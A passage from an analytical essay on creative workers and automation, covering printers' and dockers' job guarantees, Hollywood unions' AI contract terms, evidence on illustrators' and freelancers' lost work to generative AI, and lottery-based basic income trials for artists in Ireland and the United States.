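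In 1965 the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, and Big Six demanded half of the savings in wages, a far larger share than the dockers had accepted. According to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*, the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called the demand an "enormous tribute" that her struggling paper could not afford, and she got rid of the computer. The printers kept their work for a while, but there were no savings to share.

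By 1974 the printers were in a much weaker position. When they started a slowdown at the *Daily News*, the management locked them out and produced the paper without them. Yet Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, won an eleven-year contract that guaranteed jobs for life to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *New York Times*. The publishers gained an unlimited right to automate, and could shrink the workforce as printers left. They offered $2,500 to anyone who retired, and six months' paid leave to each printer. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

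Publishers promised to pay the printers for life even though they could print without them. One likely reason is that the promise costs less every year, as printers retire and nobody replaces them, while the savings continue. The printers also made their deal at close to the last moment, since a few years later they might have had nothing the publishers wanted.

The *Times*, which had been running 160 Linotype machines, printed its last issue set on them on 2 July 1978, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Composing rooms soon became what Freeman calls "ghost towns", and the International Typographical Union survived only by merging with the much larger telephone workers' union.

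Helen Zalph, a printer at the *Daily News*, described the new system in a 1981 interview, published by History Matters as *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*. Half of the printers had gone. Those who remained worked in separate cubbyholes instead of one big room, and they no longer needed to know typefaces, because the computer handled them. Zalph missed her craft, but her income was safe and she was grateful for the contract, which she called "kind of a miracle". Hers is about the closest historical case to the imaginary illustrator whom a magazine keeps on full pay to correct AI pictures.

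The guarantee gave the next generation of printers nothing. Sherman points out in *The Long Goodbye* that it stopped Big Six from bringing younger printers into the composing rooms. Freeman calls the security that printers and dockers won for one generation "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but finds that New York's unions generally could not save jobs for the generation after. Many of the workers' children wanted office jobs, which were easier to find in the 1960s, when employment in the city was growing, than in the 1970s, when it fell sharply.

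### Writers, actors and their digital copies

The dockers and printers sold employers a nearly unrestricted right to use machines, while Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions have bargained over how studios may use AI and what they must pay when they do.

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. They feared that studios would generate rough drafts with AI and hire writers to fix them, because a rewrite pays less than an original script. Under the contract they won, AI output does not count as a script or as source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. The writers' 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps all of these protections, according to the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026).

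The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in the same year. It won a rule that producers need an actor's consent to make or use a digital replica, a copy of that actor's face or voice. When a producer makes the replica with the actor's participation and uses it in her place, the producer must pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. The terms were much weaker for synthetic performers, which are invented and copy no particular person: producers mainly had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

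The 2026 actors' contract is stricter. Producers may use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's replica, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects only a handful of cases to qualify. An arbitrator decides disputes, and damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned, according to the union's summary, quoted in The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*. The clause's effect depends largely on what arbitrators accept as value, and it will protect hardly anyone if they count a lower price.

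Video game performers struck separately, from July 2024 to June 2025. Their agreement also requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and it lets performers suspend consent to new material during a strike. That clause could prove as important as the pay terms, because a studio with good replicas of its cast could otherwise keep producing through a strike, as the *Daily News* did without its printers.

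There has been at least one public dispute over enforcement. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which had given Darth Vader an AI voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to it, but their consent did nothing to protect the actors who imitate Jones in games. The union complained that the company had not bargained over replacing them.

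Quieter breaches will be hard to catch. In the old composing room, Zalph said, anyone outside the union who even touched a piece of hot metal was chased off the floor. Once reporters had their own screens, the printers couldn't tell who had corrected a story. A writer can't easily tell whether an executive's notes came from a chatbot either, so the duty to disclose depends heavily on the studios' honesty.

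These contracts also set up no fund for people who lose their work. They cover members when a company that has signed hires them, but they don't oblige any studio to make a film. The directors' guild ratified its own four-year contract in June 2026, during what *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) calls a historic slump. A company that makes dramas with entirely AI-generated casts can choose not to sign. It is too early to say how the terms have affected the number of acting and writing jobs.

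### What made the bargains possible

In each case workers could stop production, or had been able to until recently. Workers who lacked that power did much worse. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company decided to move its Brooklyn factory to Virginia, and the union had no way to keep the machines in Brooklyn. The union turned down the company's offer of severance pay and early retirement, and the workers kept campaigning to save the plant and then occupied it. The company withdrew the offer, and police cleared the pickets so that it could ship out the machinery. Six months after the factory closed, 74% of the members the union surveyed were still unemployed, according to Freeman.

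It also helped that employers bargained as a group. If one shipping company had paid into the dockers' fund and its rivals had not, the rivals could have undercut it. Unions can win a strike more easily when employers are divided, as in the recording ban, when Decca signed first, but collecting payments afterwards is easier when employers are united. The Hollywood studios also bargain through a single alliance.

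The dockers' and printers' deals also applied to a closed list of people. An employer can work out the cost of supporting 1,785 printers until they retire, but not the cost of supporting everyone who might have become a printer. These settlements protected incumbents and left out later cohorts, which is partly why employers signed them. Most of the people who would later lose out had no vote on the deals, which were approved by people on the list. New York's dockers won a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year in 1964. The port had 35,000 registered dockers in 1954 and about 8,000 in 1989, who moved 50% more goods.

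Hollywood's contracts are more open, because a newcomer gets the same AI terms as a star, but only once a studio hires her.

### Why freelance illustrators and authors cannot easily copy them

An American screenwriter usually gives up the copyright and works as the studio's employee, so she can join a union with a legal right to bargain. Novelists, who keep their copyright, are independent contractors, as are freelance illustrators. American antitrust law treats contractors as competing businesses, so if illustrators agreed on a minimum price, or jointly refused to work for magazines that use AI, their clients could accuse them of running an illegal cartel. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2022 that let many self-employed people without staff bargain together, but they still need someone willing to bargain with them.

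Illustrators have thousands of clients, many of whom buy only one picture. No association represents these clients, and a client who doesn't like an illustrators' agreement can buy from someone outside it, in another country if necessary. Authors are a little better placed, because a few large publishers dominate the trade and well-known writers are hard to replace. Authors can ask for AI clauses in their contracts, but beginners have little power to insist on them.

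A strike by illustrators would also do less damage than the dockers' strikes did, because the AI companies already have the illustrators' pictures. Nobody keeps a register of illustrators, and anyone can become one by selling a drawing, so an employer or government that wanted to offer them the printers' deal would first have to decide who qualifies.

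## Jobs, earnings and creators' own reports since generative AI

To decide which illustrators should get a deal like the printers', a government would need to know who has lost work to generative AI, and how much. Researchers have to piece this together from tests of what AI can do, freelance platform records, national job figures and creators' own accounts.

The most direct test is the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) hired 358 experienced freelancers on the freelancing website Upwork and bought examples of their past work, such as animations, logos, floor plans and sound effects. After discarding unsuitable examples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Half had cost $200 or less, and the most expensive had cost more than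 $10,000.

An AI agent, a program that can use software and carry out a long task by itself, gets the original brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, judging as a reasonable client would. The project counts as automated if most of them would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent managed this for 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were fairly cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of almost $144,000. Many failures were crude, such as eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. In November Anthropic's newest model reached 41.3%, and no other model listed on the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page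 scored above 21.3%.

The 41.3% score is an average over 23 kinds of work, from architecture to data analysis, so the score for illustration could be much higher or lower. In 2025, though, most of the few successes were creative. Agents wrote good reports, and their advertisements, logos and sound effects for a retro video game were as good as the freelancers'.

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which excludes most film-making and the rounds of revision between an illustrator and an art director. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, warn that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. But if an attempt costs a few dollars, it makes sense for a client to try AI first and hire a person only when it fails. At a 41.3%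 success rate, a freelancer whose clients all did this would lose about two jobs in five.

### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Freelancers began losing work long before AI could finish whole projects. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared changes in earnings between freelancers in occupations that the new tools affected and freelancers in occupations that the tools hardly affected.

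Suppose writers earn $1,000 a month before the release and $960 afterwards, while freelancers in the unaffected occupations go from $1,000 to $1,012. The writers earn $40 less, but if they would otherwise have gained $12 like the other freelancers, AI has cost them $52, or 5.2% of their earlier earnings. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

*Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hui and his colleagues found a 5.2% fall in writers' monthly earnings. The number of jobs fell by 2%, which implies that the average remaining job paid about 3% less. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released, freelancers who made images lost more than writers did.

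The method assumes that both groups would have fared alike without AI. If displaced writers moved into web design, for example, and pushed down earnings in the comparison group, the method would understate the writers' loss. If the comparison group used ChatGPT to get through more work, it would overstate the loss.

Another early study found a much larger decline. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts on a leading freelance platform. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the kinds of writing and coding that AI could do had fallen by 21% relative to manual-intensive work, and that posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Posts can fall much faster than jobs per freelancer, because many posts never lead to a hire and because some freelancers quit, leaving the remaining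 jobs to others.

According to *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), experienced, top-rated freelancers on Upwork did no better than the rest, and Hui and his colleagues saw some signs that these freelancers did worst.

These studies measured the effect of tools that could do very little by the standards of late 2026, so they are now mainly useful as history. The effect is probably larger today. A newer paper, Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), looked at Pixiv, a Japanese website where illustrators share their pictures. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Those who faced the most AI competition also avoided the tags common on AI images and spread their work over more franchises. These findings are evidence about what illustrators choose to draw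 and show, not about their pay. They suggest that AI can change an illustrator's work even when no client is involved.

### Two hundred thousand American jobs

Fewer posts by illustrators on Pixiv do not necessarily mean fewer jobs. The fullest recent account of jobs is Politano (2026), *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*. He calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Media employment has previously fallen this much for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and America is not in a recession now.

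Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. As in the Upwork comparison, he sets the affected workers against an unaffected group, here concerts and theatres. But he also describes how file-sharing and then streaming drove down the price of recorded music after 2000, and how musicians came to depend more on concerts. This weakens his evidence, because digital and live work had been diverging for about twenty years before generative AI and would probably have kept doing so without it.

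He also lists rival causes, including mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences leaving for social media. Newspapers and magazines have been shedding jobs for decades, and the Hollywood strikes of 2023 also fell within the period. The timing doesn't point to AI as the main cause either. The losses ran at around 50,000 a year throughout, even early on, when AI video was hardly usable. If AI were responsible for most of them, they should have grown a great deal as the tools improved. Politano does see them accelerating in recent months, so this may be starting to happen.

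AI is a more convincing explanation in graphic design, where employment was steady until recently and freelance records also support it. Even there, nobody outside the companies can directly count the jobs lost to AI. Politano points out that media firms have good reasons to keep quiet about their use of AI, since audiences may object and the firms could weaken their copyrights.

Counts of jobs by industry also include the accountants at a film studio and leave out the designers at a bank, and they probably miss most freelancers. They also show little about people who keep their jobs. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, thinks the adjustment is "already visible as reorganization of creative work", with people producing more output and more versions of it. He expects that hours could rise before pay does. A count of lost jobs would not include an artist who now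 makes three times as many drafts for the same salary, although she is worse off.

### Young workers

The best evidence on later cohorts is mixed, and it covers all occupations that AI affects, not only creative ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) finds that in America, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) finds that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but that total headcount has not noticeably fallen.

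Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This is a reason for caution about the other two countries as well, because employers worried about the economy often stop hiring beginners first, whether or not they use AI.

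If AI is part of the cause, employers seem to be using it mainly to avoid hiring young people rather than to dismiss existing staff. Among the telephone operators, by contrast, the women already at the switchboards lost most, and the would-be operators found other work. A gap in exposed jobs doesn't show whether the young people who missed out also found something else.

### Surveys, and who answers them

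Surveys reach freelancers whom job counts miss. In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published answers from 549 illustrators. Of these, 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary in the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News). More than half of respondents had earned less from illustration over the past year, and 22% of that group had lost more than half of their illustration income. Some headlines reported the 46% as almost half of all British illustrators, but the survey can't support that claim.

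Respondents chose whether to take part in the survey. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators began with a list of harms, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles, and explained that it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. Illustrators who had lost commissions therefore had more reason to reply than those who had not. The association also works with other creators' bodies that are pressing the government to act, as Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes. Their figures may well be honest, but they were gathered for a campaign.

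About 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered its 2026 survey, and 58% of them, or about 350 people, said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The share among all members would be about 12% if every photographer who had lost work replied, and about 92% if everyone who didn't reply had lost work too. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone don't narrow the range.

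Mistakes can also run the other way, since some people who answered no must have lost work to AI without knowing it.

The trend is a little more reliable than any single figure. In January 2024 the Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received nearly 800 replies. A quarter of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work to AI, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). The figures rise from a quarter to 32% and then 46%. Different people answered each time, but selection bias could explain the whole rise only if it were getting much stronger every year.

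In Japan, only about 12% of creative freelancers lost income to generative AI over a year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. They may have suffered less than the British illustrators, but they were also answering a different question. An illustrator who loses a commission to AI and replaces it with another has lost work, as the British illustrators understood it, but not income.

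### Lost pay

Creators' complaints fall into roughly three kinds, about pay, control and the meaning of the work.

Of the British illustrators, 31% had been pressured to lower their fees and 27% to deliver faster. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in a year, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. Illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group were more likely to have lost work (60%, against 36% of the rest). They may have fewer long-standing clients, though the difference could also come from the kinds of work they do.

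Collett (2025) surveyed British novelists for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% said that generative AI had already cut their income, partly by taking the other writing work that novelists often live on. In the same survey, 85% expected it to cut their income in future.

The clearest account of how fees fall comes from Hasan's interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, and 25 were students. Hasan found them through friends, referrals and Facebook groups. Sajjad Hossain described an unwritten rule among the designers he knew that nobody would make a logo for less than five dollars, but said people were now doing it for one, two or three. He blamed first newcomers who underbid, and then AI and websites that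 offer templates. Israt Jahan, who works in marketing, said that when she asks clients why they are offering less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too."

The client in Jahan's story got a discount without using AI. Similar bargaining may explain why freelancers were losing income when AI agents could complete only a few whole projects. If clients can get lower prices by saying they could use AI instead, tests of what AI can do will underestimate the harm to freelancers.

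Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind" because each of them uses AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls when everyone works faster. The illustrators in the earlier example who undercut one another were in the same position. Whether they end up poorer depends on the elasticity of demand, which interviews can't measure. Hasan cautions that only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their fees.

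### Lost control

At least as many creators resent having their work used without permission as resent losing pay. Of the British illustrators, 98% thought AI companies should ask before training on copyrighted pictures. Of the novelists, 59% said they knew companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. In a larger survey of 13,574 British authors, 77% did not know whether this had happened to them, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*.

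Most authors in that larger survey were not against such training in principle, but they wanted permission (91%), fair payment (96%) and credit (87%). Payment could therefore settle part of their complaint, provided companies asked first. Some artists have a deeper objection. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told Petre and Ticona that it "felt like a gut punch" to see AI producing art in her style, because companies were using a reputation she had trained for decades to build. Most of the creative workers Petre and Ticona spoke to were not interested in whether AI could match human art. They felt that if it could, that was only because their work had been stolen.

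Artists are also losing control over the pictures they are paid to make. Of the British illustrators, 62% had received a brief or a set of reference pictures that contained AI-generated images, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists lost work to AI and then found work fixing its output. Lamia Siddiqua, a Bangladeshi designer, said that her clients generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, and that she then redoes it her own way.

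### Lost meaning

Rajpal reports that clients now hire freelancers to check and repair AI drafts and pay them less than they once paid for original work. Writers now spend hours correcting AI mistakes when they used to spend that time getting better at writing. The finding is preliminary because Rajpal's interviews are still under way, but he points out that translators went through the same change years earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations. Fixing a fluent but wrong translation can be harder than translating from scratch.

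People in the British creative industries more widely feel that AI threatens both the worth and the security of their jobs, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Some of these predictions may be wrong, but a novelist who expects to be replaced has less reason to spend three years on a book.

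Some people in the trade think employers will accept AI even where it makes the product worse. Larry J. Cohen, a television writer who serves on a union task force on AI, told Petre and Ticona that the tools were mediocre but that studios might use them anyway for fear of being left behind. Petre and Ticona connect this with an old finding in sociology that organisations copy one another when they don't understand a technology well. If Cohen is right, some writers are losing work with no real gain to anyone. The compensation version of the distributional claim is weaker in those cases, because the studios would have no gains from which to pay the writers. Petre and Ticona spent a year on their interviews, but they also spoke to union leaders and lawyers whose job is to fight over AI, so their essay may lean towards the views of the angriest people.

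### Who gains

In a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a company that sells them templates and AI tools, 58% used AI daily but only one in four reported any financial benefit (May 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). Envato would gain from reporting a larger share who benefit, which makes the low figure more believable. More than half of the creatives didn't tell their clients they used AI. That may be wise, since Rajpal cites research in which people paid less for work done with AI even when its quality was the same.

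The people who gain from AI probably had advantages to begin with. According to Foley's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (2026), creatives who can "afford to take the risk" use AI more. A web developer in Bangladesh told Hasan that one senior designer could now do the work of four, which benefits the senior designer and the firm. Imteyaz and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. They found that many used AI to teach themselves new skills, but these freelancers had to learn in their own time and had no convincing way to prove the skills to clients.

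Artists also gain from AI in ways other than money. Gallup found that they use it mainly early in a project, to try out ideas and organise their work. It adds that recorded music eventually created new markets, while concerts remained central to musical life. That is true of music as a whole, but it did little to help the musicians who lost their jobs in cinema orchestras.

Music now offers the best evidence of whether audiences want what AI makes. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically played by computers set up to collect royalties. If fraud is still that common, people are choosing AI tracks for less than half a percent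 of their listening.

So uploads are a poor guide to competition. Most people who upload AI music probably earn almost nothing from it, and some of those who do earn money are cheating. Deezer also labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners might well hear more of them on a service that promoted them. Subscribers pay the same whether a person or a machine made the song, so AI's low cost gives them no reason to switch, but it gives magazine editors a strong one. Composers of jingles and background music sell to buyers like those editors, and could lose all of that work without affecting Deezer's figures.

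### Where the records and the reports disagree

Writers' jobs on Upwork fell by 2%, while 46% of illustrators reported having lost work. Much of the gap arises because the first figure measures the change in the number of jobs, while the second counts everyone who lost any work. An illustrator who gets 50 commissions a year and loses one to AI has lost work, but only 2% of her jobs. The Upwork figure is also an average for an early version of ChatGPT, while the illustrators were surveyed in 2026.

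Freelancers' own reports and the Upwork records disagree more seriously about who loses. Of Hasan's 30 freelancers, 21 used AI and 16 said it was replacing work, but 11 of those 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners, those who did not update their skills, or those in other trades. One web developer thought AI was very bad for graphic designers but said demand for his own work was still high. In the Upwork records, top-rated freelancers were affected too, which suggests that some of these people are too confident. Hasan thinks the belief that others will be replaced works as a kind of insurance. The reports and the records could still both be right, because a beginner who never wins a first job hardly appears in the records, while an established freelancer has more work to lose.

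Photographers who had lost work put their average loss at about £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). Yet the photographers who responded also reported that their income had risen by 10%. Those who lost the most may have left the association, so that only the more successful remain to answer. Or photographers may be counting as losses jobs they hoped to get, some of which would have gone to a rival anyway. The illustrators' association warns against blaming AI for everything, since illustrators have also faced a weak economy and years of shrinking budgets.

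The records and surveys don't cover people who would have become illustrators without generative AI, and they don't show whether the losses will fade. Economists who followed laid-off employees for many years found that lower earnings can last, but the early platform studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release.

Almost everyone in these studies lost work without compensation, so their lost pay does not help test the distributional claim. The complaints about control and meaning count somewhat against it, but people who are short of money may mind these things more than they would if their income were secure.

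## Cash support for artists and others: what trials found

The creators in those surveys mostly lost work and got nothing in return, so their answers can't show how they would have felt with a secure income. Governments and charities have given other artists, chosen by lottery, a secure income for a few years. None of these schemes was meant to help people who had lost work to AI, but they show what artists do with a steady payment while people still buy their work.

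The lottery makes the results much more convincing. Suppose an arts council pays the hundred most promising of a thousand painters, and they paint more than the rest over the next year. They would probably have done so without the money. If the council draws names at random, the winners and losers start out alike on average, so a large difference between them later must come from the payment. The Upwork studies had no lottery, so they had to assume that writers would otherwise have fared like other freelancers. A lottery makes that assumption unnecessary, as long as people accept the group they draw and answer the surveys afterwards.

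| | Ireland | New York State | Texas and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Artists and creative arts workers | Artists in financial need | Adults aged 21 to 40 on low or modest incomes |
| Recipients | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Payment | €325 a week, taxable | $1,000 a month | $1,000 a month |
| Length | August 2022 to February 2026 | 18 months | 3 years |
| Comparison group | 997 people, paid €650 a year | Unsuccessful applicants, 4,384 of whom answered a survey | 2,000 people, paid $50 a month |

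### Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts

The Irish pilot grew out of a taskforce on how the arts could recover from Covid-19. Applicants had to show that they worked in the arts or had recently trained for it, and could offer evidence such as reviews, income or two rejected grant applications. Officials drew recipients' names from 8,206 eligible applicants, according to *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024).

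The lottery's two groups differed somewhat from the start, because only 27 people turned down the payment, while 408 turned down a place in the control group, which meant filling in long surveys for very little money. Feldkircher and O'Donnell, who worked for the department that ran the pilot, therefore compared changes over time. In the first year, recipients cut their work outside the arts from 8.4 to 6.4 hours a week, while the control group went from 9.6 to 10.3, so the payment reduced this work by 2.7 hours a week.

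After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, including 5.3 more on making work, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). They had also finished an average of 3.9 more works in the previous six months. Part of the effect came from fewer recipients giving up. The share of the control group who had done no arts work for six months rose from 6% to 13.5%, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%.

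In the first year, recipients spent almost 8 more hours a week on their artistic practice, 1 more on leisure and 2.7 fewer on other jobs. Feldkircher and O'Donnell found no change in sleep, housework, care, exercise or volunteering, which leaves about six extra hours a week unexplained. Many small changes could account for them, but recipients may also have overstated their time on art. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants might have had an incentive to give answers that would keep the policy going.

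Recipients of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, which summarises an analysis by Alma Economics. But they spent €333 a month more on their art, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*. After those costs, they earned slightly less from their own work than they would have without the payment. They were better off because of the payment itself, which was about €1,413 a month before tax.

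About 31% of recipients said they could live on arts work alone, against 22% of the control group, according to RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts*. The question's wording may explain part of the difference. The tax authorities treated the payment as self-employment earnings, so some recipients may have counted it as income from art.

The payments greatly reduced hardship and low mood. After two years, about 30% of recipients could not afford at least two of eleven basic items, such as a warm waterproof coat, compared with 50% of the control group. About 54% had recently felt depressed or downhearted, compared with 75% of the control group, a wider gap than after one year. Both groups were much worse off than the general population on these measures.

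The payment did not change the prices artists got for commissions. This is some evidence against the concern that clients would pay artists less if the state paid them too. But participation was anonymous, so clients usually couldn't tell who received the payment, whereas they would know under a scheme that covered every artist.

### The official cost-benefit estimate

Alma Economics estimated that society got back €1.39 for every euro the pilot cost. By its yearly figures, the scheme cost about €114 million in all, though the government's headline figure is €105 million. The state recovered about €36 million in tax and more than €6 million in lower welfare payments, which left a net cost of about €72 million. The benefits came to just over €100 million:

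- better psychological wellbeing among recipients, about €80 million
- the value of the art to audiences, based on what people say they would pay for culture, about €17 million
- extra earnings from art, less the earnings lost from other jobs, about €2.6 million
- tax on those extra earnings, about €0.9 million.

The result therefore depends mainly on the value the economists placed on people feeling better. If they had set that value a little over a third lower, the scheme would only have broken even. If they had left it out, each euro would have produced 28 cents of benefit. Being less anxious is a real benefit and should be counted, but the €1.39 does not measure money that the state or the economy got back.

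### What replaced the pilot

In October 2025 the Irish government announced that its Basic Income for the Arts scheme would become permanent, although individual payments are temporary. A new lottery gives 2,000 people €325 a week for three years, after which a different 2,000 take their place (Baker 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). The 2027 budget provides €34.4 million for a full year of the scheme (Casey 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*).

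More than 10,000 people applied, but by early December 2026 officials had selected only 1,247. They cannot fill the remaining places until they have settled the last appeals. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) quotes unsuccessful applicants who call the process "maddening". Baker, who writes for a network that campaigns for a universal basic income, is disappointed that the new scheme is more restrictive and bureaucratic than the pilot.

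Artists in the pilot worried about what would happen to their careers when the money stopped, according to the Government of Ireland's *Recipients of Basic Income for the Arts share their experiences*. The payments ended in February 2026, and the final report is still to come. Until researchers follow these artists for a few years, we won't know whether the extra works helped them earn a better living later or whether they went back to their other jobs.

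### Artists in New York

Creatives Rebuild New York, a programme funded by three large foundations, gave $1,000 a month to artists who could not meet their basic needs. It chose recipients through a lottery that entered applicants from disadvantaged groups more than once, so recipients and unsuccessful applicants differed from the outset. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026) corrected for this in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* by giving some people's answers more weight than others'.

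The researchers were testing a theory by the economist David Throsby. Most economic models treat work as something people do only for the pay, so free money should make them work less. In Throsby's theory, artists enjoy making art and take other jobs only to reach an income they can live on.

Suppose an illustrator works 40 hours a week and needs $800 to live on. Drawing earns her $10 an hour and office work earns her $30. She does 20 hours of each, which brings in exactly $800. If someone gives her $200 a week, she can move ten hours from the office to drawing and still have $800:

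(30 hours × $10) + (10 hours × $30) + $200 = $800

The New York artists moved in the same direction, but by much less. Unsuccessful applicants spent about 19.4 hours a week on their art. Recipients spent 3.9 hours more than that, and 2.4 hours less on jobs outside the arts. Overall, they worked slightly more. They earned about $3,700 a year less from jobs outside the arts, but the study found no clear change in their income from art.

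Noonan and Woronkowicz also estimate that total earnings fell by $11,600 a year. Because this is close to the $12,000 recipients received each year, they conclude that artists used the money to free up time and kept their income about the same. That may be right, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $32,000 to a gain of about $9,000.

Another serious weakness of the survey was that about 56% of recipients answered it, but only 23% of unsuccessful applicants did. If unsuccessful applicants who had given up art were less likely to reply, the comparison group would look more active than it was, and the true effect would be larger than the survey found. If recipients, out of gratitude, exaggerated how much art they made, the true effect would be smaller.

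Noonan and Woronkowicz counted hours, so their results don't show how many works the artists finished. A separate study of the same programme found that the money improved artists' motivation and artistic output and reduced their debts, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation*.

### Low-income adults in Texas and Illinois

The OpenResearch trial shows what non-artists do with similar money. It has the best data of the three, with response rates of 96% or more, official earnings records, and time diaries on a phone app. The payment raised the average participant's household income by about 40%.

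*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar they received, so they kept most of the gain.

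Recipients mainly used the extra time for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues found no meaningful increase in childcare or job search. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. There was no sign that the payments let people hold out for a better job, as supporters often hope. Recipients were more likely to have applied for work recently, but they applied for fewer jobs, and the jobs they got were no better in pay or conditions.

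Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and smaller amounts on durable goods and education. They felt better than the control group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. In Ireland, the difference lasted at least two years. The Irish artists may have gained more because the money let them do work they cared about, or because the state was recognising them as artists. They also had more reason to tell researchers that the scheme was working.

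Artists seem to use cash to do more creative work, while other people use it to work a little less, and both groups are spending their time as they prefer. This fits Rushkoff's view that people want creative work for its own sake. It also suggests that replacing a displaced illustrator's income would help her practice more than the same payment would help the working life of someone who disliked the job they lost.

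### What a trial cannot show

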